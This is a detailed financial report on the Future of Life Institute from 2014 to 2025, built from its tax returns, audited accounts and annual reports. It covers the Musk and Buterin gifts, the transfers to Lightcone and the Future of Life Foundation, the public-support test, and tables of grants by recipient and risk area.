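# The Future of Life Institute's finances and grants, 2014–2025

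## What the tax returns record, and FLI's finances from 2014 to 2020

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The EA Forum lists its five founders as Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, became president, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was also an early donor. FLI makes grants, organises conferences and open letters, and lobbies governments. From its founding in 2014 until the end of 2020, it was small, had unpaid officers and took in about $13.5 million in total. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency that it recorded as worth about $666 million.

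### How to read the returns and accounts

Most of what outsiders can learn about FLI's finances comes from Form 990, a public return that most US tax-exempt organisations file each year with the IRS, the US tax authority. Its most important figures are revenue for the year (gifts, investment income, and gains or losses on assets sold), expenses (including grants), and net assets (what the organisation owns minus what it owes at year end). A non-cash contribution, such as shares or cryptocurrency, counts as revenue at its value on receipt. If the price falls before the organisation sells the asset, the return records a loss, but the recorded value of the gift doesn't change.

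Behind the main form come schedules, each for one kind of detail.

| Schedule | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A | The legal ground on which the filer is a public charity and not a private foundation |
| B | Large donors; the public copy omits their names and addresses |
| C | Lobbying and political spending |
| F | Activity and grants abroad, usually by region |
| I | US organisations given more than $5,000, with amount and purpose |
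| J | Details of pay for the highest earners |
| L | Transactions with insiders |
| M | Non-cash contributions |
| R | Related organisations, meaning separate entities tied to the filer by control or shared directors |

Because of its legal status, FLI files the ordinary Form 990. The public returns do not name its donors, which makes the early gifts harder to trace. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one donor or family, file Form 990-PF instead and must disclose who gave them money.

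Audited accounts report the same finances under different rules. An independent accountant examines the organisation's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present its position fairly. FLI's recent accounts are in the German parliament's lobby register, and they do not always match the returns line for line. FLI's *2023 financial statement* lists revenue of $5,050,994, while the return for that year lists $4,717,340. The $333,654 difference is a loss on the sale of assets, which the return subtracts from revenue and the accounts list separately. Net assets in the two documents agree to within a dollar.

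FLI wrote its annual reports for supporters, with rounded figures and pie charts, so they are less precise than the tax returns. They are still useful for the early years because FLI explains in them what the money was for, and in one year the difference between the report and the return is a clue.

### Revenue, expenses and net assets, 2014–2020

The figures below come from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in the news organisation's free database of returns.

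| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |
| Total | $13,491,785 | $11,131,574 | |

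All but about $5,000 of the revenue came from contributions. Each year's closing net assets equal the previous year's plus revenue less expenses, to within a dollar, so FLI evidently held cash or something close to it, not investments that changed in value. FLI's first return had to be a full one because its revenue was $1,329 over the limit for a shorter form, which organisations can file if they have revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000.

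No officer was paid in these seven years. The line for other salaries is also empty, although FLI did have staff. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker and one of FLI's main early backers, wrote in *Future of Life Institute — General Support* that in March 2016 FLI needed about $150,000 a year for a two-person communications team. FLI presumably hired these people as contractors.

### Musk's $10 million and the two grant rounds

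In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and soon afterwards Elon Musk announced $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI's notice, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), described the money as a donation to FLI and, a line later, as a pledge. Musk used the word "committing", as quoted in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015).

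FLI opened a call for proposals on 22 January. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million in a first wave of grants to researchers at universities and other nonprofits, for projects lasting up to three years. Project grants were to range from roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and grants for new research centres could reach $1.5 million. Universities could take no more than 15 per cent for overheads. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel ranked them.

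Some 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. On 1 July FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 winners. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every grant. The largest, $1.5 million, was for a centre led by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom to study AI strategy. The second largest, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for work on aligning AI systems with human values. The smallest was $20,000. Four of the 37 grants paid for conferences and teaching. The listed amounts add up to $6.7 million, $0.4 million less than the report's headline figure of $7.1 million.

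The round exceeded its planned $6 million because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), written when GiveWell and Open Philanthropy still shared staff, explains that Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million and required FLI to spread it evenly over three years. A one-year project could draw only on the first year's $2 million, so a round containing short projects could not have spent the full sum. Open Philanthropy's staff decided to contribute after reading the applications and concluding that good ones would go unfunded. They also asked some applicants to stretch short projects over more years, and many agreed. They liked the final selection but complained about FLI's candour. FLI was raising money from them while also advising them on the proposals, and when they read the first-round applications they found "significantly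 fewer very strong proposals" than FLI's information had implied.

FLI launched a second competition in December 2017, this time limited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at all cognitive tasks. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 181 teams requested a total of $47 million. Ten teams shared $2 million, which Musk again provided, according to Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018).

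### How the money reached the researchers

FLI's 2015 return shows revenue of $2.1 million, too little to include a $10 million gift. Annual revenue never rose above $3.3 million before 2021.

Timing explains part of this, because Musk had promised the money and under his terms it was paid out in installments. The first round was to use $6 million over three years, and Kumar wrote that FLI would keep the other $4 million for the areas that proved most promising. The 2018 round used $2 million of that reserve, so FLI's announcements up to 2018 account for $8 million of the $10 million.

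An intermediary explains another part. FLI's call for proposals stated that the grants would go through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity in California. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which legally owns the money and pays grants on the donor's advice. As the adviser, FLI would collect and review proposals and recommend grants, and the fund would pay them and deal with the universities' grants offices. FLI's later paperwork is consistent with this plan. Its 2015 report lists the sums under the heading "Amount Recommended", and on another page FLI thanked the community foundation for managing the fund. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) shows an "FLI Fund" checking the grantees before payments began on 1 September. The sponsor, not the adviser, reports money entering and leaving such a fund on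 its tax return, as gifts received and grants paid.

Not every dollar went that way. If it had, FLI's returns would contain only its running costs, a few hundred thousand dollars a year, but a comparison with the annual reports shows that they contain a good deal more.

| Year | Spending in FLI's annual report | Share for AI research | Expenses in the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.9 million | 89% | $1.7 million |
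| 2016 | $2.6 million | 84% | $2.7 million |
| 2017 | $2.0 million | 61% | $2.0 million |

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) nearly agrees with that year's tax return. It lists donations of $3.3 million, the same as the revenue in the return. Research took about $2.2 million, 84 per cent of the year's spending, and the total spending in the return is too large to exclude it. So money for the research teams was passing through FLI's own books by 2016 at the latest. The donor-advised fund may have paid FLI, which then paid the universities, or Musk may have paid FLI directly. The returns don't show which, because the public copies omit donor names.

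The two documents differ by $1.2 million for 2015. The most likely reason is that the donor-advised fund paid that much directly to researchers while FLI counted it as its own work. The difference is very close to Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,186,000, and the totals are compatible with two explanations. Open Philanthropy's money may have been held in the donor-advised fund, in which case a first $2 million from Musk could have made up nearly all of FLI's $2.1 million in revenue. Or FLI may have booked the grant as its own revenue, which would fit GiveWell's description of it as a grant to FLI. The grant would then be more than half of the year's revenue, leaving at most $0.9 million from Musk and everyone else.

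They are not compatible with a single payment of $10 million into FLI's accounts. FLI also did not record the later instalments as a debt, since its liabilities at the end of 2015 were $1,677. The rules of the grant round help explain this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), a committee would review every multi-year grant annually and could raise, cut or end it, so a team with a three-year award had no firm claim on the second and third years. Research spending from 2015 to 2017 totalled about $6 million, according to the annual reports. That leaves roughly $1.1 million of the announced $7.1 million for 2018, when FLI's expenses peaked at $3 million and the AGI grants also began.

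### Other early donors

After Musk, Open Philanthropy is the early donor with the clearest record, because it publishes its grants. It gave $1,186,000 in 2015, then general support every year through 2020: $100,000 in 2016, $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018 (to cover two years), $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020. The 2017 grant was mainly for [running the AGI competition](). The six grants total $1,912,000.

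Tallinn's gifts are harder to total. FLI credited him with paying for the whole Puerto Rico conference, which accounted for most of the roughly $145,000 that FLI spent on conferences in 2015, or 5 per cent of its reported spending that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for donors, began in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from him. The EA Forum lists $500,000 in support from that fund to FLI but gives no years. Some of it must have arrived in 2019 or after 2020, because FLI's 2020 contributions from everyone other than Open Philanthropy were about $306,000.

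In its reports, FLI also thanks Matt Wage, Jacob Trefethen, Nisan Stiennon, Sam Harris, Alexander Tamas and Brian Corcoran, without giving amounts. Small donors were numerous but cannot have added much to the totals. In 2016 FLI counted 143 donations, and only eight donors gave $5,000 or more.

### What the money bought

Research was the largest category in each year for which FLI published a breakdown of its spending. By the end of 2016, the grantees had produced more than 40 academic publications. These included work by Russell's group on how a machine can learn a person's goals by cooperating with that person, and a paper from Bostrom's grant on AI systems that do not resist interruption. The grantees produced another 33 papers in 2017.

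FLI spent little on nuclear work. In 2016 it planned a campaign to persuade institutions to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. The campaign was to cost about $100,000, half of it for research to identify those companies. In its report for the year, FLI put nuclear projects at no more than 2 per cent of its spending, or about $52,000. With FLI's help, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted to withdraw its $1 billion pension fund from such companies. Open Philanthropy supported FLI that year but doubted the campaign, because it thought success at divestment probably had only a weak link to nuclear policy.

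In 2017 outreach and education grew to 26 per cent of spending, or about half a million dollars. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) attributes most of this to the website and videos. The videos included *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film about cheap autonomous weapons, which drew around 60 million views. In January 2017 FLI brought 146 people to Asilomar in California for a conference that produced 23 principles for AI development. It also gave $50,000 that year to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who refused to approve a nuclear launch during the Cuban missile crisis. In 2018, 244 organisations and 3,187 people signed FLI's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles.

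Spending then dropped to $1.3 million in 2019 and under $0.5 million in 2020. Revenue held up for a year longer, which left a surplus of $1.1 million in 2019. FLI ended 2020 with $2,360,211 and no liabilities. Nearly half of that money came from the 2019 surplus, and the total would cover about five years of spending at the 2020 rate.

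## The 2021 cryptocurrency gift and where the money is held

FLI started 2021 with $2.4 million and finished it with $537.1 million. By the end of 2022 it had $11.6 million. Falling cryptocurrency prices account for part of the drop, but FLI gave most of the money to other organisations that year. The largest recipient on record, the Lightcone Foundation, now supplies almost all of FLI's income.

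### Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain platform on which many other cryptocurrencies run. These include Shiba Inu (SHIB), a meme coin whose price depends mostly on jokes and attention. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports Buterin's explanation that SHIB's creators sent him half of their supply to help promote the coin. He gave part of it to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2021. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes the donation as "large and unconditional".

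The quoted price of a meme coin is a poor guide to how much money a gift of this size will raise, because it reflects trades of ordinary size, and selling a large share of the supply pushes it down. FLI nevertheless had to record the tokens at their value when it received them.

### From $670.5 million in gifts to $11.6 million in net assets

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from FLI's returns, as collected by ProPublica. Revenue excludes changes in the value of assets FLI had not yet sold. The table shows these changes in a separate row, calculated as the amount needed to reach the closing balance.

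| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $670,530,459 | $21,898 |
| Investment income | $2,559,652 | $4,357,514 |
| Loss on assets sold | −$123,558,439 | −$90,006,069 |
| **Revenue** | **$549,531,672** | **−$85,626,657** |
| Expenses, including grants | −$16,065,773 | −$379,048,482 |
| Unrealised gains or losses and other changes | $1,237,357 | −$60,810,824 |
| Net assets at start of year | $2,360,211 | $537,063,467 |
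| **Net assets at end of year** | **$537,063,467** | **$11,577,504** |

FLI's 2021 contributions included $665,882,523 in non-cash gifts, according to the line-by-line copy of the return at Intellispect, a commercial database. This is the source of the $666 million figure, and presumably of Politico's March 2024 headline, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*. FLI never had that much to spend, because it lost $123.6 million on sales that year, nearly 19 per cent of the gift's booked value.

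Buterin puts the amount FLI cashed out at about $500 million, which is roughly consistent with the tax return. The booked value less the loss on sales is $542.3 million, which is what FLI would have received if it had sold every token in 2021 and lost money on nothing else. Any tokens it still held at year-end would bring the cash total closer to Buterin's figure. The balance sheet doesn't show whether it held any. It lists $78.0 million in cash and savings, $335.0 million in investments other than publicly traded securities, and $123.9 million in "other assets" with no breakdown.

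The 2022 revenue is negative because FLI's losses on sales were about twenty times its income. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 give a combined loss of $150.8 million on assets sold and assets still held. Subtracting the $90.0 million of sales losses in the return leaves $60.8 million of unrealised losses, which matches the gap in the table.

FLI lost about $274 million on its holdings over the two years, but grants accounted for more of the fall in its net assets.

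### The 2022 transfers

FLI's accounts for 2022 list $372,709,520 in grants to charitable organisations. The grants database Kindora lists the recipients and purposes of FLI's US grants. It dates the largest ones to 2025, but the recipients' own tax returns date them to 2022.

| Recipient | Amount in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162.6 million |
| Future of Life Foundation (FLF) | $25.0 million |
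| Other US organisations | about $4.1 million |
| Not identified | about $181 million |
| Total | $372.7 million |

The Lightcone Foundation is a charity registered in Nevada. It is not connected to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. FLI described its payment as a grant to establish Lightcone, "a related organization to FLI". Lightcone's first return, reproduced by Siviq, another commercial database, lists the same sum, $162,587,667, as its only contribution that year. About $112.6 million of this was in publicly traded securities, leaving $50.0 million in cash. Lightcone had no employees, and its stated mission is to support FLF's charitable work, mainly by making grants.

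FLF received $25,025,000, which FLI said was "to establish and fund" it. The smaller US grants were $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation, also a related organisation, and $1.1 million for Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity project.

The recipient of the other $181 million, a larger sum than the grant to Lightcone, does not appear in these lists. The money probably went abroad, because FLI would have had to name a US recipient on Schedule I, whereas Schedule F usually requires only the region of a foreign recipient. Lightcone's return lists one foreign affiliate, Future of Life Institute Europe, which has a Geneva address and gives its activity as "grantmaking". It is a plausible recipient, but neither the accounts nor the grant lists connect it to the money. The commercial lists may also be incomplete.

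FLI told its supporters little about this. Its 2022 annual report mentions "a major organizational restructuring" and gives total spending of $4.4 million for "FLI activities". The report lists a selection of five grants, the largest being the $1.1 million for Wise Ancestors, and omits the grants to Lightcone and FLF. FLI wrote that its income for the year was about $10,000 and that it had covered the rest of its spending from "our endowment". By the end of 2022, most of what remained of Buterin's gift was no longer on FLI's balance sheet.

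Some money also went into donor-advised funds, the arrangement FLI had used for Musk's grants. In 2021 FLI gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". Lightcone gave the same foundation another $10 million in 2022 and reported on its return that it was for a donor-advised fund. FLI's 2021 payment was very likely for one too, since FLI's 2022 report again lists grants as amounts "recommended". Neither FLI's assets nor Lightcone's include this money.

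### The public-support test

US tax law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it can show otherwise. Private foundations pay a tax on investment income and must pay out roughly 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. A charity like FLI usually avoids this status by showing that it has broad public support.

The test covers the current year and the four before it. At least one third of the charity's total support must come from the public. Total support includes gifts and investment income but not gains or losses from selling assets. Gifts from any one donor count as public only up to 2 per cent of total support, while gifts from government and from other publicly supported charities generally count in full. A charity that falls short of one third can still qualify with at least 10 per cent if other facts show that it seeks and attracts public support.

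The law also lets a charity leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation if the charity's public character attracted the gift, the size was unusual or unexpected, and counting it would endanger the charity's status. The IRS also considers whether the donor controls the charity and whether the gift came with conditions.

FLI's figures for 2017–2021 show how much depends on the exception. The calculation below treats all the non-cash gifts of 2021 as Buterin's.

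| | Gift counted | Gift excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Total support, 2017–2021 | $681.0 million | $15.1 million |
| Most that one donor can add to public support (2%) | $13.6 million | $0.3 million |
| Gifts from everyone else, before the cap | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Public support needed (one third) | $227.0 million | $5.0 million |

With the gift included, FLI could count $13.6 million from Buterin and at most $12.5 million from everyone else as public support. Together these make $26.2 million, or 3.8 per cent of total support, which is far below one third and also below the 10 per cent minimum. The percentage is low because the whole gift counts towards total support, but only an amount equal to 2 per cent of that total counts as public support.

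Without the gift, FLI could pass the public support test, though not automatically. It would need $5.0 million in public support, with each private donor capped at about $302,000. That would take at least 17 private donors giving that much, or more donors giving less. Gifts from other public charities would make passing easier. Outsiders can't do the full calculation without donors' names.

A charity that passes the test in one year also keeps its status for the next, so a single failure does not change its status immediately. If FLI passed in 2020, the 2021 figures could have affected its status from 2022. Buterin's gift would have stayed in the five-year window until 2025.

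### FLI as a supporting organisation of FLF

FLI no longer relies on this test. On its 2024 return, also reproduced by Siviq, it claims public-charity status as a Type II supporting organisation of FLF. A supporting organisation avoids private-foundation status through its legal tie to another public charity, so it doesn't need broad public support of its own. In Type II, the same people control or manage both organisations. FLI confirmed on the return that the same people made up a majority of both boards.

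The change came in 2022 or later, since FLF did not exist in 2021 and FLI must have claimed its status on a different basis that year. Lightcone's 2022 return already lists FLI as Type II. Lightcone is also Type II and, like FLI, supports FLF.

FLI reported all of its 2024 expenses, $17,399,051, as support for FLF, although its list of US grants for that year includes none to FLF. FLI explained on the return that its grants to others further FLF's work because the two organisations have the same mission. Lightcone made the same argument about the $10 million it gave to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

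FLF must show public support in the long run to keep its own status. The tax rules exempt a new charity from this test for its first five years if it can reasonably be expected to attract public support. For FLF, those years end with 2026.

### The money that comes back

In 2023, FLI spent $16.3 million against revenue of $4.7 million, drawing mainly on its remaining investments. Lightcone has since paid for nearly all of FLI's spending.

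| Year | Revenue | Received from Lightcone | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4,717,340 | $4,250,000 (probably) | $16,317,712 | $1,207,674 |
| 2024 | $21,273,381 | $21,050,000 | $17,399,051 | $5,088,435 |
| 2025 | $45,386,506 | $45,197,838 | $46,191,762 | $4,277,841 |

The evidence is best for 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for that year record $45.2 million from Lightcone, and the auditors note that one donor accounted for 99 per cent of revenue. FLI's return for 2024 reports $21,050,000 from related organisations but does not name them. The German parliament requires lobbying groups to disclose large donors, and FLI's entry for 2024 in the parliament's Lobbyregister (2026) lists an unrestricted gift of about €20.2 million from Lightcone. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists another gift from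 Lightcone, of about €38.5 million, for 2025.

The donor of the $4.25 million in 2023 is less certain. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 and 2023 record it as a donation of investments without naming the donor. Lightcone is the likely source, since its 2024 money to FLI also came as investments. FLI then sold investments to cover its expenses, including $18.6 million worth in 2024.

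Kindora lists a further grant of $6,511,558 from FLI to Lightcone. It must date from 2023, because the figures in Lightcone's 2022 return rule it out and FLI's 2024 grant list does not include it. If the $4.25 million did come from Lightcone, FLI gave Lightcone more that year than it received from it.

### Why the website and the return disagree

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page for 2024 puts income from individual and new donors at $85,000, while its tax return shows contributions of $21.1 million. The website leaves out $21,050,000 from Lightcone, a related organisation. The other contributions on the return come to $86,620, close to the website's rounded figure.

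FLI explains on the page that the difference between income and spending came "out of our endowment". This must mean the money at Lightcone, since FLI's own net assets rose by $3.9 million that year. In a newer version of the page, with figures for 2025, FLI changed the wording to "our funds functioning as an endowment", an accounting term for money that a board treats as an endowment but is still free to spend.

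FLI treats Lightcone's money as its own savings on its website, but reports it in its returns and accounts as a gift from a separate charity, which is legally correct. FLI also answered "no" on its 2024 return when asked whether it held endowment funds of either kind, directly or through a related organisation. That answer is hard to reconcile with the website's description of the money.

FLI's balance sheet understates the money available to it, because it has been able to draw on Lightcone as needed. Its own net assets of $4.3 million at the end of 2025 would cover about five weeks of spending at that year's rate.

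### What Lightcone and FLF hold

Lightcone's latest return in Siviq's database, for 2022, shows assets of $147,693,240 and no debts. Lightcone held $129.5 million in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in stakes in private companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds and $100 in cash. It had lost $5.6 million on paper since receiving the money and had made one grant, the $10 million for the donor-advised fund.

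By a rough estimate, about $84 million remained at the end of 2025. This adds FLI's $6.5 million to Lightcone's 2022 assets and subtracts the $70.5 million that FLI received over the next three years. The estimate ignores investment returns, gifts from others and any grants that Lightcone made elsewhere, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. At the 2025 rate of $45 million a year, $84 million would last less than two years.

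FLF is smaller. It took in $25,035,877 in 2022, all but $10,877 of it from FLI, according to Cause IQ's summary of its return. It spent nothing that year and ended it with about $25.0 million. FLF has since become active, and at the end of 2025 it owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other shared costs, while FLI owed it $430,343 for consulting fees.

### Buterin's criticism in 2026

In March 2026 Buterin distanced himself from FLI in a post on X, CryptoPotato reported. He wrote that his donation did not mean he agreed with FLI's current political stance on AI. He warned that big political campaigns for AI safety could have authoritarian results, or provoke a global backlash, if governments and corporations fought for control of the technology.

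Buterin's disagreement gives him no claim on the money. FLI describes the gift as unconditional, and its 2021 return lists all of its net assets as free of donor restrictions. Lightcone's 2022 return, however, lists everything Lightcone held as restricted. FLI was Lightcone's only donor that year, so any restriction presumably came from FLI. On its *Finances* page, published with the 2025 figures, FLI calls Buterin "our largest donor by far" and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

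## Grants to other organisations since 2021

FLI reported $403.1 million in grants for 2021–2024, but only about $8.0 million went to named US organisations outside its own network. Most of the rest went to related organisations, to a donor-advised fund or, in 2022, to recipients not named in the grant lists. FLI supported more outside work than the $8.0 million, because it also recommended many grants from donor-advised funds, and those payments do not appear on its own returns.

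### Grants in the 2021–2023 returns

The Future of Life Institute's audited accounts show $9,199,231 in grants to charitable organisations in 2023. This total is a misleading measure of how much FLI gave away, because most of it went to two related organisations. Lightcone received $6,511,558 and the Improve the News Foundation received $2.1 million. All other organisations received $587,673, or 6 per cent of the total.

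Yearly totals at Grantable, another grants database, confirm that the Lightcone payment dates from 2023. Grantable lists four US grants in 2023 and twelve in 2024, with a 29.7 per cent fall in total value. The 2024 grants came to $6,285,957, so the 2023 grants must have come to about $8.94 million. Of the grants in Kindora's list that could date from 2023, only one set of four adds up to that amount, and it includes the Lightcone payment.

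FLI has published other totals for 2023. An earlier version of its accounts gives a total of $9,856,990, which is higher by the $657,760 that the audited version lists separately as "contracts and awards". The tax return gives $9,449,231, probably because it counts some of those awards as grants.

The table lists the US grants for these three years, apart from the 2022 transfers that established Lightcone and FLF.

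| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $10,000,000 | Charitable work in support of FLI's mission |
| 2021 | Improve the News Foundation | $3,250,000 | Truth-finding tools |
| 2021 | The Future Society | $120,000 | Advocacy on the EU AI Act |
| 2022 | Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 | Improving the "informational ecosystem" |
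| 2022 | Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 | Launch of Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity platform |
| 2022 | Good Ventures Foundation | $161,865 | Fellowships for machine-learning researchers |
| 2023 | Lightcone Foundation | $6,511,558 | Funding for Lightcone |
| 2023 | Improve the News Foundation | $2,100,000 | Improving the "informational ecosystem" |
| 2023 | CAF America | $292,264 | Projects at three foreign institutions |
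| 2023 | The Future Society | $35,000 | Advocacy on AI governance |

Improve the News received $8.3 million over the three years, slightly more than the named outside US organisations received combined over four years. The outside total includes Wise Ancestors, a borderline case. FLI's executive director was on Wise Ancestors' board by the end of 2025, but FLI did not label it a related organisation when describing the grants.

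FLI also reported small sums without named recipients. In 2021, according to Intellispect, it gave $103,000 to individuals in the US and $50,000 abroad.

### Grants in the 2024 return

The return for 2024 has no grants to Lightcone, FLF or Improve the News. Siviq reproduces all twelve entries on Schedule I.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $2,470,096 | Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and university research on nuclear war |
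| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $1,500,000 | General support |
| Federation of American Scientists | $750,000 | Study of AI's effects on global risk |
| CAF America | $619,861 | University research on nuclear war |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $365,000 | Work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Foresight Institute | $247,000 | Worldbuilding course and tools |
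| Wise Ancestors | $169,000 | Biodiversity conservation |
| Longview Philanthropy USA | $100,000 | Solutions to collective action problems |
| Future Coalition | $25,000 | Advocacy for "human-centered" AI |
| Legal Priorities | $15,000 | Research on global governance institutions |
| Metagov | $15,000 | Research on global governance institutions |
| Effct | $10,000 | Prize in a contest about superintelligence |
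| **Total** | **$6,285,957** | |

Schedule F lists a further $1,046,661 in grants abroad, broken down only by region. Sub-Saharan Africa received $665,111, Europe $331,550, South Asia $25,000, South America $15,000 and North America outside the US $10,000. The African figure is hard to explain from FLI's announcements. FLI gave sixteen research awards of $15,000 that year, many of them in poorer countries, but these totalled only $240,000. FLI also gave $125,000 to individuals in the US.

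### Recipients behind intermediaries

A charity's Schedule I lists the organisations it paid, even if they pass the money on. FLI uses intermediaries in at least three ways, and Schedule I omits different information in each case.

Grants from a donor-advised fund appear only on the sponsor's tax return, mixed with grants from its other funds and without the adviser's name. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which includes the rules for a recent grant round, warned applicants that FLI might pay them through such a fund, which would make the fund's sponsor the "ultimate grantor".

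FLI also funds particular projects through intermediaries. The $2.47 million it gave the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2024 was for named projects, but the return doesn't list the amount for each. Its 2023 grant to CAF America, which passes money from US donors to charities abroad, was for Teesside University in Britain, the UQAM Foundation in Canada and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. Schedule I lists money sent this way as a US grant, so the Schedule F total understates what FLI gives abroad.

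Other recipients have no charitable status of their own and rely on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money for them. CARMA, a research group on the risks of advanced AI, gets its FLI funding through Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs. Only the sponsor's name would normally appear on Schedule I.

The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists sixteen grants under the heading "Amount Recommended".

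| Recipient | Amount recommended in 2023 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $1,858,000 | AI safety research |
| Alignment Research Center | $1,401,000 | Testing what advanced AI models can do |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $769,000 | UK think tank on extreme risks |
| University of California, Berkeley | $600,000 | Training in AI policy |
| AI Objectives Institute | $500,000 | Talk to the City and Moral Mirror projects |
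| Center for Humane Technology | $500,000 | AI policy and messaging |
| Redwood Research | $500,000 | AI alignment research |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $481,000 | Work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| University of Chicago | $380,000 | Existential Risk Laboratory |
| The Future Society | $365,000 | AI governance |
| Ought | $358,000 | AI tools for reasoning |
| Foresight Institute | $290,000 | Existential Hope and Tech Tree programmes |
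| Oxford China Policy Lab | $252,000 | Risks from US–China competition |
| AI Impacts | $162,000 | AI forecasting |
| Collective Intelligence Project | $150,000 | Public input into AI governance |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | General support |
| **Total** | **$8,588,000** | |

Only The Future Society also appears among the four US grants in the 2023 return, with a grant of $35,000. FLI can't have paid the others through Schedule F either, because the return leaves only about $510,000 for individuals and foreign recipients combined after the US grants. That is less than the award to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience alone.

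Most of the $8.6 million therefore came from somewhere else, very likely the donor-advised money at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, to which FLI and Lightcone had each contributed $10 million by the end of 2022. Adding FLI's $10 million payment in 2021 to the awards of 2023 would count much of the same money twice. FLI may also have paid some awards over several years. The $365,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in the 2024 return could be a later instalment or a new grant.

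The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives amounts for three of the projects covered by the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's grant. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, received $294,160 for a project on long-term thinking in politics. Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy, received $250,000, and Tarbell received $150,000 for journalism about AI. If FLI paid all three in full in 2024, $1,775,936 remained for the Collective Intelligence Project and the nuclear research.

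Some awards in the report are larger than the payments in the return. The Federation of American Scientists won $1.5 million for an 18-month project, but the return shows half that amount. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI won $1.85 million, $350,000 more than the return shows. A $109,564 award to the University of Virginia, for Anton Korinek's research on the economics of advanced AI, is missing from the return. FLI may have paid these amounts later or through a donor-advised fund.

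### AI, nuclear and biological risk

The return divides spending by activity, such as grantmaking, education and policy work, not by risk. The table therefore classifies grants by risk using the purpose of each grant, as described in the return or by FLI. It covers the sixteen awards of 2023 and the twelve US grants of 2024, and is based on the assumption that FLI paid Encode, Tarbell and The Elders in full through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2024.

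| Area | Awards listed for 2023 | US grants in the 2024 return |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $7.15 million | $3.08 million |
| Nuclear war | none | $0.62 million |
| AI or nuclear war, split unknown | none | $1.78 million |
| Several risks, or no particular risk | $1.44 million | $0.64 million |
| Biodiversity | none | $0.17 million |
| Biological risk | none | none |
| **Total** | **$8.59 million** | **$6.29 million** |

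One column lists awards and the other lists payments, so they do not show a trend. The 2023 column also leaves out the nuclear-war research programme, which FLI lists separately.

AI is the largest area in the 2023 list, at 83 per cent. In 2024 the nuclear share could be from 10 to 38 per cent, depending on how the Silicon Valley Community Foundation divided the money. The higher end is more likely, because the Collective Intelligence Project received only $150,000 in 2023. If it received a similar sum in 2024, about $2.2 million, or 36 per cent, went to nuclear research.

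Some grants could go in another row of the table. The Federation of American Scientists' grant is listed under AI, but its project also covers nuclear deterrence, bioengineering and cyber security. No other 2024 grant has a description that mentions a biological risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the University of Chicago's laboratory both work on extreme risks in general, and may spend some of their grants on biological risks.

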